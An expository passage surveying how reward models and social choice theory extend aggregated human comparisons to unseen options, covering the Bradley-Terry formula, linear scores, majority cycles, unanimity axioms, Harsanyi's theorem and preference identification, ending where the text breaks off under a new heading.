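# Extending aggregated human preferences to options nobody has evaluated

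## From comparisons of a few options to a score for every option

Preference learning fits a statistical model to choices people have made and uses it to predict choices they have not made. The data are usually comparisons, in which a respondent sees two options, such as two chatbot answers or two policy proposals, and picks the better one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, points out that people often find comparing options easier than scoring each one, and that they do it more reliably. But respondents can compare only so many options, and the options that an engineer or a planner would like to rank may be practically unlimited. A chatbot can produce more answers to one question than any group of people could read. Much of the value of preference learning therefore comes from applying it to unseen options, meaning options that no respondent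 evaluated.

The main application is now training language models. Developers first fit a reward model, a function that gives any option a single score, to the respondents' comparisons. The language model then answers many prompts (questions or instructions), and the reward model scores each answer. An optimization procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

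For problems with a checkable answer, such as competition mathematics, a program that tests correctness can do the scoring instead. In the experiments in *Where and What to Reward* (2026), language models trained with such a program stayed weak on open-ended requests, whatever prompts they were trained on. Models trained with a reward model did better, and better still when the training prompts were also open-ended. They scored 34.3 on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of everyday instructions, after training on mathematics problems and 61.2 after training on chat requests.

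### Elections and reward models

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and its standard case is an election. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares elections with the training of reward models. An election has a fixed, finite list of candidates, every voter can rank all of them, and the output is a winner or a short list of winners. A reward model is trained on people's judgments of a sample from an unlimited set of options. Each respondent sees only a small part of that sample, with no guarantee about which respondents judge which options, and the model must also score options that nobody evaluated. Dai and Fleisig liken this to an election that measures how good the current candidates are and also how good any future candidate would be.

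An ordinary voting rule cannot score an option nobody has evaluated, because it counts votes and that option has none. A description of each option that does not depend on votes makes this possible. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) treats this as the major difference between classical voting and reward modelling. In reward modelling, the data cover a relatively small set of options, "identified by their (known) features", and everything else has to be inferred from those.

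### Features and the Bradley-Terry formula

Features are the list of numbers by which a model describes an option. For a policy proposal they might be its cost and the number of households it reaches. For a piece of text they are normally an embedding, a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from the words. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, used embeddings of 768 numbers for short statements on political and social questions. The simplest score is a weighted sum of the features:

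r(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Here x₁ to x_d are the option's features and w₁ to w_d are weights that the comparisons determine. Ge and colleagues call the study of such scores linear social choice. They assume that each respondent's preferences also come from a weighted sum, with personal weights. This assumption has some basis in practice, since one common way to build a reward model is to put a single linear layer on top of a language model's embedding. But developers often train the embedding together with that layer, so the linear case is a simplification.

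Each option could instead have a score of its own that doesn't depend on features. Nasipuri and colleagues combine the two approaches by adding a separate correction for each option to the weighted sum of its features. With these corrections, the score can reproduce any ranking of the options in the data. A new option has no correction because nobody has compared it, so only the weighted sum can score it, and the weighted sum alone rules out many rankings. Nasipuri and colleagues give the example of three options with a single feature, whose values are 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks the options from the highest value to the lowest, and a negative weight ranks them from the lowest to the highest. The weighted sum cannot produce the other four possible rankings, including the two that put the middle option first, no matter how many respondents like that option best.

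To connect scores with comparisons one needs a rule for how often a respondent picks the option with the higher score. Nearly all reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(a respondent prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Equal scores give 50%. A difference of 0.5 gives 62%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Fitting the model means choosing the weights that make the observed choices most probable, or equivalently minimizing the sum, over all comparisons, of

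log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

This is logistic regression on score differences. Because the formula uses only differences, adding 10 to every score doesn't change the predictions, and a score on its own doesn't measure quality. With chatbots, respondents compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt doesn't change the predicted choices either. If an answer to a medical question scores 3 and an answer to a cooking question scores 2, that is no evidence that people think better of the medical answer.

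### Generalizing and aggregating

Fitting one score to many people's comparisons both generalizes and aggregates, which Dai and Fleisig treat as separate tasks. Generalizing extends judgments about the options in the data to other options. Aggregating combines many people's conflicting judgments into one. Either can occur alone, since a music service that learns one listener's taste only generalizes and a council election only aggregates. In Dai and Fleisig's assessment, research on training from human feedback had dealt almost exclusively with generalizing, which is reasonable as long as respondents do not really disagree.

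The Bradley-Terry formula makes it easy to overlook that the fitted scores may combine the preferences of people who disagree. Suppose 73% of the answers favour option a over option b. Every respondent could have the same mild preference and choose a about three times in four, or 73% of them could firmly prefer a while 27% firmly prefer b. The fitted difference between the two scores is about 1 in both cases, but it estimates a shared preference in the first case and is a compromise between two groups in the second.

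Real respondents often resemble the second case. In *TasteRoute* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2026), nine people judged and ranked videos that different AI systems had made from the same request. They agreed more about which videos were bad than about which was best. Two respondents agreed on the better of two videos 83–85% of the time when at least one of them had rejected one of the videos as unacceptable. When both videos were acceptable and free of flagged defects, agreement fell to 57% for videos made from text and 62% for videos made from an image and text, compared with 50% by chance.

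So fitting a score applies an aggregation rule, a procedure for turning many people's preferences into one ranking, whether or not anyone chose that rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that pooling comparisons from many people "does not recover a neutral 'human preference'". The result depends on which options people compared, the assumed formula for choices and the loss that the fitting minimizes. In the idealized case of unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for each option, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their Borda score, the average share of respondents who prefer an option to another drawn at random. Voting theorists judge such rules by requirements like unanimity (an option that everyone prefers to another must rank above it) and majority consistency.

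In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) name three directions of generalization: to unseen responses, to unseen prompts, and from the sampled respondents to a wider population. Suppose students at one university compare short answers to cooking questions, and a score is fitted to their comparisons. Using the score on a long answer to one of those questions extends the students' judgments to an unseen response. Using it on answers about tax law extends them to unseen prompts, and using it to steer a chatbot for pensioners extends them to people outside the sample. A score that generalizes well in one direction may not do so in another. For example, it may predict the students' views on tax answers very well and still misjudge the pensioners' views on cooking answers.

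### An unseen combination of two features

This example, with invented figures, extends a weighted sum to an unseen response. Suppose a chatbot's answer has two features. The first is 1 if the answer takes the user's side in a dispute and 0 if it stays balanced. The second is 1 if the answer praises the user and 0 if not. Respondents have made two comparisons, in which 73% prefer an answer with features (1,0) to one with (0,0), and 62% prefer (0,1) to (0,0).

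Under the Bradley-Terry model, a share p corresponds to a score difference of ln(p/(1−p)). The two weights are therefore ln(0.73/0.27), about 1, for the 73% share and ln(0.62/0.38), about 0.5, for the 62% share. The option (0,0) scores 0, and the unseen option (1,1), an answer that both sides with the user and praises them, scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. From this difference of 1.5, the model predicts that 82% of respondents would prefer (1,1) to (0,0).

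Nothing in the data confirms the 82%. It comes from the assumption that the effects of the two features add up. To see this, give the score a third term, a weight c multiplied by the product of the two features:

r(x) = 1·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ + c·x₁x₂

The product is 0 for every option that respondents saw, so any value of c fits both comparisons equally well. With c = 0 the prediction is 82%, but with c = −2.5 the unseen option scores −1 and the prediction falls to 27%.

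| Comparison | Share in the data | Prediction with c = 0 | Prediction with c = −2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) over (0,0) | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| (0,1) over (0,0) | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| (1,1) over (0,0) | no data | 82% | 27% |

More respondents would not help if they answered the same two questions. A million of them would fix the weights 1 and 0.5 to several decimal places but leave c undetermined. Worse, the usual margin of error around the 82% would shrink, because its calculation assumes the additive formula. Testing the model on answers set aside for that purpose would not help either, since both versions of the score predict those answers equally well. The data are even compatible with every respondent ranking (1,1) last.

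People sometimes dislike a combination of things that they like separately. The two features in the example are based on an experiment, *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), in which 224 people in the United States discussed self-driving cars with one of four versions of a chatbot. The chatbot either adapted to the user's stance or stayed balanced, and its manner was either complimentary or neutral. Adapting to the user's stance raised trust in the neutral chatbot and lowered trust in the complimentary one. A weighted sum cannot represent this, because it adds the same amount for taking the user's side whether or not the answer also contains praise. The experiment measured trust in separate groups and asked nobody to compare two answers directly, so it does not supply a value for c, but it does give a reason not to assume that c = 0.

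The same difficulty is well known from referendums in which people vote on several proposals separately. A voter may support a higher property tax only if a plan to improve the roads also passes. *Cubic Preferences and the Character Admissibility Problem* (2018) calls such preferences nonseparable. Even when preferences are separable, adding up separate votes can produce a package that nobody voted for. Suppose three voters decide on proposals A, B and C. The first accepts only A and B, the second only A and C, and the third only B and C. Each proposal passes with two votes of three, although no voter accepted all three. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) discusses this as the paradox of multiple elections. With nonseparable preferences, the winning package can even be every voter's last choice, as in a case constructed by the political scientists Dean Lacy and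 Emerson Niou.

### Majority cycles

Aggregating preferences can go wrong even when respondents have judged every option. Suppose three respondents rank answers A, B and C. If the first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each respondent is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, known as a majority cycle or Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century mathematician who described it.

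No score can agree with all three majorities, because r(A) would have to exceed r(B), r(B) exceed r(C), and r(C) exceed r(A). Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that, without ties, a score that agrees with every majority exists exactly when the majorities form no cycle. They also showed that some three options in any longer cycle form a cycle themselves, so checking every set of three is enough.

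A Bradley-Terry model's predictions for the cycle depend on which pairs respondents compare. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives A, B and C the same score and predicts 50% for each pair, where the true share is 67%. If they compare only A with B and B with C, each observed share of two thirds becomes a score difference of ln 2, or about 0.69. Adding the two differences gives a prediction that 80% would prefer A to C, but only 33% do.

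How often majority cycles occur depends a lot on the material. Tam and colleagues found one in 7% of their sets of videos. In one set, the three respondents' favourites formed a cycle, so any winner would have been the first choice of only one of them. Cycles among the top options are rarer in politics. *BallotRank* (2026) looked for a Condorcet winner, an option that a majority prefers to each of the others. It found one in 536 of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States and 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections, but in only 73.62% of 22,309 polls on a free online voting service. An election with a Condorcet winner can still contain a cycle among the lower options, which these figures don't count.

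Liu and colleagues prove a more pessimistic result, that with three or more respondents, the probability of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of options grows. The proof assumes that respondents draw their rankings independently at random, though some options can be more popular than others. People who share opinions and reasons do not rank options independently, and the election results suggest that the assumption overstates the problem for short ballots. The risk of cycles is much harder to dismiss when one prompt has thousands of possible answers, many of them about equally good, though a cycle among a few middling answers matters less than one among the best.

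## What would count as a faithful extension

When majorities form a cycle, no score can agree with all of them, so "what people want" is too vague a target for an extended score. Researchers use several more precise tests, and a score can pass one and fail another. They compare the score with the vote respondents would have cast on the new options, or measure how well it predicts votes left out of the fitting. They also check whether it satisfies certain requirements, called axioms, on every pair of options, including unseen ones.

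### The vote that respondents would have cast

An extension is faithful if it ranks unseen options the way the chosen aggregation rule would have ranked them, had the respondents judged them. Faithfulness is relative to a rule because the same votes can support different rankings. Suppose three of five respondents rank three options A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. A rule that counts majority wins puts A first, because A beats both B and C by three votes to two. The Borda score, which averages an option's share of the votes against each other option, puts B first. A gets 60% against both B and C, while B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. Ranking B above A is an inversion, a case in which the score ranks two options opposite to the view of a majority of respondents, or of all of them.

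If A were the unseen option, an extension that placed it below B would be faithful to the Borda rule but would contradict the majority, which prefers A. Some developers fit a Bradley-Terry model to everyone's answers, which resembles the Borda rule. Halpern and colleagues point out that many others first reduce the answers on each pair to the majority's choice. A model fitted to those choices follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat in a majority vote.

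An option's Borda score also depends on which other options it is compared with. In the example, A would have the higher Borda score if C were left out. So somebody has to decide which options to compare a new one with, and for text there is no natural list. For example, a chatbot that paraphrases one answer ten times adds ten options to the comparison.

### Accuracy on votes left out of the fitting

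Developers more often measure accuracy by setting some comparisons aside, fitting the score to the rest, and counting how many of the choices in the first group it predicts. The result depends on how much people disagree. If respondents split 60 to 40 on every pair, a score that ranks the majority's choice higher in every pair predicts only 60% of the votes.

Accuracy is also an average, and an average can hide a serious reversal. Suppose 100 people judge 100 pairs. They split 90 to 10 on 99 of the pairs and agree unanimously on the last. A score that matches every majority predicts 90.1% of the votes. A score that reverses only the unanimous pair still predicts 89.1%, and that figure doesn't show that the lost point comes from a pair on which everyone agreed.

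In *Representative Social Choice*, Qiu (2024) gives conditions under which such an average carries over to issues outside the sample. The framework assumes a large population and many issues, such as which of two answers is better. Each data point is one person's opinion on one issue, with the person and the issue drawn at random. From these data, a procedure must produce collective answers to all the issues, chosen from a limited range. For a reward model, this range is the verdicts that some setting of its weights can produce.

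For issues with two outcomes, Qiu takes a standard theorem from machine learning and applies it to this setting. The quantity of interest is agreement, the share of people who hold the collective view on an issue, averaged over issues. With probability at least 1 − δ, agreement in the sample lies within ε of agreement in the population, for every set of collective answers in the permitted range at once, if the number of sampled votes is at least

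(c/ε²) · V · (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

The constant c is unspecified, so the formula shows how the required number of votes grows but not the number itself. V is the VC dimension, a measure of flexibility. It is the largest number of issues on which the permitted answers include every combination of yes and no. For a weighted sum of d features, V is at most d, so with embeddings of 768 numbers it is at most 768, however many texts there are to compare. Halving the error takes slightly more than four times as many votes. With the required number of votes, the permitted answers that match the most sampled votes come within 2ε of the best permitted answers for the whole population.

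This explains how a finite sample can support conclusions about an unlimited number of options, but the guarantee has two gaps. First, it holds only on average, over issues that come up as often as they did in the sample. If ε is 1%, the collective answers could be wrong on every issue in a topic that makes up 1% of the total. Second, even the best permitted answers may be bad. For example, a score based on a single feature can never rank an option with a middling value of that feature first. If everyone likes that option best, the score must contradict a unanimous preference, however large the sample is. Qiu's version of unanimity allows for this by applying only when two permitted sets of answers differ on a single issue and the whole population agrees on that issue. The chance of choosing the worse set must then shrink exponentially as the sample grows.

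Issues with three or more outcomes pose another problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy both unanimity and independence of irrelevant alternatives without making one voter a dictator. Independence means that the collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two. The Borda rule violates independence, which is why the order of A and B above depended on C. Qiu proves a similar result for samples. If a procedure may return any collective ranking, it cannot satisfy unanimity, independence, and convergence together. Convergence means that the order of two outcomes must settle as the sample grows, unless the population is evenly split.

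Limiting which rankings are possible can remove the conflict. Suppose a jury ranks acquittal, community service and prison for each of two burglars, one of whom stole ten times as much as the other, under a rule that the smaller theft never gets the harsher treatment. For the smaller theft, moving a lighter outcome up the ranking never breaks the rule, but moving a harsher one up might. Qiu shows that the conflict is unavoidable if, for some issue, the moves that never break a rule form a circle through three or more outcomes. Such a circle exists when a defendant's case is unconnected to the others, because every ranking is then possible. For any pattern without such a circle, Qiu constructs an example that meets all the requirements. Restricting the rankings that a score can produce may therefore have a benefit as well as a cost, but one would have to check case by case whether a given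 kind of reward model avoids the circle.

### Axioms for pairs that nobody compared

The two axioms that matter most here apply only to options on a fixed list. Unanimity requires a rule to rank a above b whenever every respondent prefers a to b. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences on all pairs form a single ranking, the rule returns that ranking.

Dai and Fleisig extend such axioms to every option that the features can describe and to everyone in the population, including people who never took part. Person i has weights θᵢ, and the strength of that person's preference for a over b is θᵢ·(a − b), the weighted sum of the differences between the options' features. The definitions also use a margin ε, so that one can disregard slight preferences. A shared score f satisfies

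- unanimity, if f(a) − f(b) > ε whenever θᵢ·(a − b) > ε for every person i
- Condorcet consistency, if f(a) − f(b) > ε whenever the average of θᵢ·(a − b) over the population is greater than ε.

In classical voting theory, a Condorcet-consistent rule elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Dai and Fleisig write that the average in their definition "captures the idea of majority preference", but the average can favor an option that most people rank lower. Suppose three people's preferences for a over b have strengths +1, +1 and −3. Two of the three prefer a, but the average is −1/3, so with ε = 0 the definition requires the score to put b first, against the majority.

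There is a case for doing so, since the third person has more at stake. But the standard is then average benefit, which is much harder to infer from comparisons than a majority is. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the three people pick a with probabilities of 73%, 73% and 5%. Their pooled answers favour a by 50.3% to 49.7%, although the average strength of preference favours b. Halpern and colleagues explain that pooled choice shares cannot in general reveal average strengths, because the formula compresses large differences more than small ones.

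Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, use head counts and no margin. If each respondent scores options by a weighted sum of their features, a respondent's choice between a and b depends only on the difference x = a − b, a direction in the space of all possible feature lists. A shared score with weights θ satisfies unanimity over the whole space if θ·x > 0 for every direction x such that θᵢ·x > 0 for every respondent i, where θᵢ is that respondent's weights. The condition applies even if nobody has compared two options that differ in that direction.

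Their majority version replaces "all respondents" with "a strict majority", and a rule satisfies it if it returns such a θ whenever one exists. Often none does. Suppose three respondents each care about one feature only, a different one for each, so that the features of an option are also the three respondents' scores for it:

| Option | Respondent 1 | Respondent 2 | Respondent 3 | Who prefers it to the option above |
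|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Q | 1 | 1 | −3 | 1 and 2 |
| R | 2 | −2 | −2 | 1 and 3 |
| S | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 and 3 |

A score that followed the majority at every step would rank S above P, although all three respondents prefer P.

Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that the majority version is desirable even where a suitable θ exists. If 51% of respondents share one set of weights and 49% share another, the score must use only the larger group's weights, and a shift of two percentage points would switch it to the other group's. In many applications, a compromise that changes gradually with the size of each group would be preferable. Unanimity avoids this problem, but it often applies to few cases because large groups rarely all agree. Partly for this reason, Hollender and Kraiczy apply it mainly to a handful of written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which they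 treat as the voters.

### Which shared scores respect unanimity

Suppose there is at least one direction x₀ that every respondent prefers. Without one, every score satisfies unanimity trivially. With one, a linear shared score satisfies unanimity over the whole feature space exactly when its weights have the form

θ = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + αₙθₙ

where no α is negative and at least one is positive.

Such weights are sufficient. If every respondent prefers x, then every θᵢ·x is positive, and so is their weighted sum when the weights are non-negative and not all zero.

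The converse follows from Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. The non-negative combinations of θ₁ to θₙ form a cone. By the lemma, either θ lies in this cone or there is a direction z such that θᵢ·z ≥ 0 for every respondent while θ·z < 0. If θ lies outside the cone, a move in direction z lowers the shared score even though no respondent objects to it. This doesn't yet violate unanimity, because some respondents may be indifferent. Now let x = z + t·x₀, where x₀ is the direction that everyone prefers and t > 0. Then θᵢ·x is positive for every respondent, and θ·x is still negative if t is small enough. Everyone prefers a move in direction x, but it lowers the shared score, which violates unanimity. So if the score satisfies unanimity, θ must lie in the cone. The coefficients can't all be zero, because θ·x₀ would then be zero instead of positive.

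For example, suppose the features are an answer's detail and clarity, and two respondents have weights (2, 1) and (1, 3). A shared score with weights (1, 0) lies outside the cone, even though both respondents value detail. If a change lowers detail by 1 and raises clarity by 3, the first respondent's score rises by 1 and the second's by 8, but the shared score falls by 1.

*Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) also uses Farkas's lemma, to show that when two groups merge, a Pareto condition holds exactly when the merged group's utility is a sum of the two groups' utilities with positive weights on both. The same reasoning shows how much Dai and Fleisig's Condorcet consistency requires of a linear score. If we treat the population average as a single respondent, the cone shrinks to a ray, so the shared weights must be a positive multiple of the average weights.

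The result is an idealization of real reward models because it assumes linear preferences and tests the score on every direction in feature space, while the features of actual texts fill only part of that space. A score outside the cone therefore might not rank any real pair of texts against everyone's preferences. Ge and colleagues also proved that fitting a score to comparisons does not guarantee that it lies inside the cone.

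Unanimity also doesn't determine how much weight each respondent gets. Setting α₁ to 1 and the rest to 0 satisfies it, but then one respondent decides everything. A score can therefore respect unanimity everywhere and still contradict the majority's preference on most disputed pairs.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi arrived at the same kind of weighted sum in 1955. His options are lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. Each individual values a lottery by its expected utility, and so does a planner who chooses for the group. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) sets out how the conclusion depends on the unanimity condition. If the planner is indifferent whenever everyone else is, the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant, but some weights may be negative. If the planner ranks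 one option at least as high as another whenever every individual does, the weights can all be non-negative. If the planner also strictly prefers an option whenever at least one person does and nobody has the opposite preference, the weights can all be positive. Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, which *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) gives as the reason for the many later proofs.

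The two results get their linearity from different sources. Expected utility is linear in probabilities, so the probabilities in a lottery play the same role as features in a reward model. A lottery over outcomes that people have already evaluated is unseen in a mild sense, and its value follows from the theory of rational choice under risk. No comparable theory implies that people's opinions of a text are linear in an embedding, so this is a modelling assumption, and it has to cover texts whose content is new.

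Nascimento also shows that the theorem holds approximately when its condition is slightly violated. Suppose that whenever everyone likes one option at least as much as another, the planner's utility for the first is at most ε below its utility for the second. Then the planner's utility differs by at most ε/2 from some weighted sum of individual utilities with non-negative weights. The proof covers any convex set of options on which the utilities are linear, so it applies to linear scores on a bounded region of feature space. Over the unbounded space, violations cannot stay small, because the size of a reversal grows in proportion to the distance between the two options.

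Like the unanimity axiom for reward models, Harsanyi's conditions do not determine how much weight each person gets. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* needs a further axiom to show that the weights must be equal. Equal weights also presuppose that everyone's utilities are on a common scale. Multiplying one respondent's utilities by ten does not change which option they prefer in any pair, but it gives them ten times the influence on the sum.

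### People who have no view until someone asks

All this assumes that respondents already have preferences about a new option, or weights that imply them. Much research in psychology and political science suggests that often they don't. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated, and concluded that many respondents had no opinion to report. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. In John Zaller's account of public opinion, people hold many partly conflicting considerations and answer from whichever come to mind. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this research to reward models and reports similar instability in people's ratings of chatbot answers.

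If the wording of a question and the order of its options help to produce a vote, there may be no fact about how the respondents would have voted on an option that nobody showed them. In that case, an extension could be neither faithful nor unfaithful to how they would have voted.

The best reply is to define the vote by a procedure. Once the wording, the order and the information given to respondents are fixed, each person has some probability of picking a over b, even if the preference forms on the spot, and a score can be more or less accurate in predicting that probability. Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of this. They think that someone who chooses a in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They also think that many judgments are genuine preferences, especially those between clearly better and clearly worse answers. Signs of a genuine preference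 are that it is stable over time and across equivalent wordings, predicts what the person does, and fits their related attitudes.

The reply makes faithfulness meaningful again, but only relative to the procedure, and the choice of procedure can decide the outcome. Suppose 90% of respondents pick option a under one wording and 40% under another. If half of the questions use each wording, a wins with 65%. If only a fifth use the first, the result is a tie. A probability of 50% is also ambiguous, since it may come from someone torn between two serious considerations or from someone who has no view and answers at random. Ghafouri and colleagues would keep the first person's answers and exclude or downweight the second's. They reject the idea that a richer statistical model of noise could handle both, because an answer that contains no information about values needs different treatment from one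 that depends on the framing. Consistent answers can mislead too, because respondents asked for the more "helpful" answer may each reliably apply a different reading of the word, such as informative, comforting or practical.

Unanimity suffers least from this objection. We can count each person under each reasonable wording as a separate respondent with separate weights. If all these respondents prefer a to b, the researchers' choice of wording doesn't matter, and the result about the cone holds for the longer list of weights. But a longer list leaves fewer directions that all respondents prefer, so the axiom settles fewer pairs.

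## What the answers settle about a new option, and which questions settle more

Even if respondents have stable preferences and never make mistakes, their answers about old options may imply nothing about a new one. Chevaleyre, Lang and colleagues (2011), in *New Candidates Welcome!*, study elections in which new candidates join after people have voted. For example, while colleagues are choosing by email when to meet, a room may become free at another time. Each voter has ranked the original candidates, and a new candidate could belong anywhere in each ranking. A possible winner wins, or ties for first place, under at least one way of completing the rankings, and a necessary winner does so under every way.

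A new candidate is always a possible winner, because all voters might rank it first. They might also all rank it last, so the old votes contain no information about it.

The old votes do limit what can happen to the original candidates. Suppose 13 people vote, and a has 6 first places, b has 4 and c has 3. The candidate with the most first places wins, and one new candidate, y, joins. Candidate a wins if nobody puts y first. Candidate b can tie for first place if two of a's supporters move to y, since a and b then have 4 votes each. Candidate c cannot win, because a would have to lose three votes and b one, and y would then have 4 votes to c's 3. In general, when k new candidates join, an original candidate x can still win exactly when

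votes(x) ≥ (1/k) · Σ max(0, votes(z) − votes(x))

where the sum runs over the original candidates z. It counts the first places that stronger rivals have to lose, and the new candidates must take all of them without overtaking x. For c the sum is 4, so c needs 4 votes if one candidate joins but only 2 if two join. With two newcomers, any of the three original candidates can still win. None of them is a necessary winner even with one newcomer, because every voter might put the newcomer first.

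### What a weighted sum adds

Features make it possible to draw conclusions about the newcomer. In the linear model, a respondent with weights θ prefers one option to another when θ·d > 0, where d is the difference between the options' features. Suppose a respondent's answers show that they prefer the differences d₁ to dₘ. Then for any non-negative numbers λ₁ to λₘ that are not all zero,

θ·(λ₁d₁ + … + λₘdₘ) = λ₁(θ·d₁) + … + λₘ(θ·dₘ) > 0

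The respondent must also prefer every such combination, whatever their weights are. These combinations form a cone, as in the result on unanimity, but this cone consists of feature differences for a single respondent.

Suppose the features are again detail and clarity. In one comparison, a respondent preferred an answer with one more unit of detail, a difference of (1,0). In another, they preferred an answer with one more unit of both, a difference of (1,1). A new answer has three more units of detail and one more unit of clarity than an old one. Since (3,1) = 2·(1,0) + 1·(1,1), the respondent must prefer the new answer, and we call the pair settled. If the new answer is only one unit clearer, a difference of (0,1), the pair is open, because different weights fit both recorded choices but favour different answers. The weights (1,1) favour the new answer, while the weights (2,−1), which describe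 someone who likes detail and dislikes clarity, favour the old one.

With more features and more answers, a linear program can do this check. For a new difference x, it looks for the weights that fit the respondent's answers and are least favourable to x:

minimize θ·x subject to θ·dⱼ ≥ 1 for every preferred difference dⱼ

The 1 only fixes the scale of the weights, since multiplying them all by the same positive number changes no preference. If the minimum is positive, the respondent must prefer the new option. If the minimum is positive with −x in place of x, they must reject it. If neither minimum is positive, the pair is open. If no weights meet the constraints, no weighted sum fits the respondent's answers. By Farkas's lemma, this test finds every settled pair. For (3,1), the program minimizes 3w₁ + w₂, which equals 2w₁ + (w₁ + w₂) and so is at least 3. For (0,1), it minimizes w₂, which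 can fall without limit if w₁ rises to compensate.

The answers settle very little when there are many features. If x is not a sum of multiples, positive or negative, of the differences that a respondent has judged, we can change the weights so that the verdict on x flips and all the recorded answers stay the same. With an embedding of 768 numbers, a respondent's 20 comparisons therefore settle almost no new pairs. Even one comparison per feature may not settle much. Suppose there are ten features and ten comparisons, each of which changes a single feature, so we know which direction the respondent prefers on each. A new option that differs on all ten is settled only if the respondent likes every change or dislikes every change, which is true of 2 of the 1,024 possible patterns.

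The test also treats every recorded answer as correct. Suppose the respondent has weights (1,1) but clicks the wrong button in the second comparison, which records a preference for (−1,−1). Adding this to (1,0) gives (0,−1), so the test result is that the respondent must reject the clearer answer. That is wrong, and without the misclick the pair would have stayed open. The consistency check misses the error because weights such as (1,−2) fit both recorded answers.

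### Counting settled respondents

People's answers can settle which option a majority prefers even when they leave many individual preferences open. Suppose 100 people have answered questions about old options, and their answers imply that 55 of them prefer the new option x to the old option a. Then x beats a whatever the other 45 think. If the answers instead imply that 45 people prefer x and 30 prefer a, with 25 still open, support for x is between 45% and 70%. It wins if at least 6 of the 25 prefer it, ties if 5 do and loses otherwise.

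Open respondents often have something in common, so needing only about a quarter of them does not by itself make x's victory likely. All 25 may have answered the same two questions in the same way, and they may all turn out to dislike clarity. Treating them as 25 independent coin tosses would make x's victory look far more certain than it is.

The same counts also bound x's Borda score. The score must lie between the average of the lowest possible support for x against each old option and the average of the highest. This range may be wider than necessary, because the weights that would make an open respondent reject x in one comparison may make them accept it in another.

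Researchers can often settle the comparisons that earlier choices leave open without showing anyone the new option. In the linear model, a respondent's choice between two old answers that differ only in clarity also determines which answer they would prefer in the new pair that differs only in clarity.

### When more answers are enough

With two features, a respondent's weights are a direction on a circle. The answers (1,0) and (1,1) narrow the weights to an arc of 135 degrees. They settle a quarter of the directions in which a new option could differ from an old one and leave the other three quarters open. Six questions in evenly spaced directions leave 1/6 open. If the researcher instead chooses each question to halve the remaining arc, six questions leave 1/32 open. The respondent is nearly indifferent between the options in the last open pairs.

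Much of this progress depends on linearity. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2018), in *Preference Identification*, consider someone who chooses between numbers from 0 to 1 and always prefers the larger. An experimenter assumes only that the person's preferences are continuous, so that tiny changes to two options do not reverse a strict preference. The experimenter asks about every pair of fractions strictly between 0 and 1, one pair at a time. From the infinite list of all the answers, the experimenter could conclude that the person likes 1 at least as much as 0. After any finite number of answers, however, some continuous preference fits all of them and still ranks 0 above 1.

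Chambers and colleagues solve the problem by adding an order that everyone is assumed to respect, such as preferring more of every good, or a lottery with better chances of a high prize. The options used in the questions must also come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and the questions must eventually compare every pair of the options used. Then any preference that fits the answers gets closer to the true one as answers accumulate. They point out that such an order makes no sense for some choices, such as those between different kinds of objects that people rank differently. The same is true of most choices between chatbot answers, because we can't assume that all respondents prefer longer or more formal ones.

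A later paper on the same question, *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019), proves convergence for locally strict preferences, subject to some regularity conditions. A preference is locally strict if, whenever someone likes x at least as much as y, they strictly prefer some option very close to x over some option very close to y. This rules out whole regions of options among which a person is indifferent. Weighted sums satisfy the condition unless all the weights are zero. The paper also shows that when respondents make mistakes, the preference that best fits their answers still converges to the true one.

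Rankings are easier to recover than scores. In the 2018 paper, any ranking that fits the data converges, but utility functions, which assign the scores, converge only if they are chosen carefully. An analyst who fits a particular formula may therefore rank new options correctly but misjudge the distances between them.

These results assume one person who answers an unlimited number of questions, but real data sets are very different. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) cites January 2024 data from LM Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbot answers. About 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes, fewer than three each on average.

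### One answer per person

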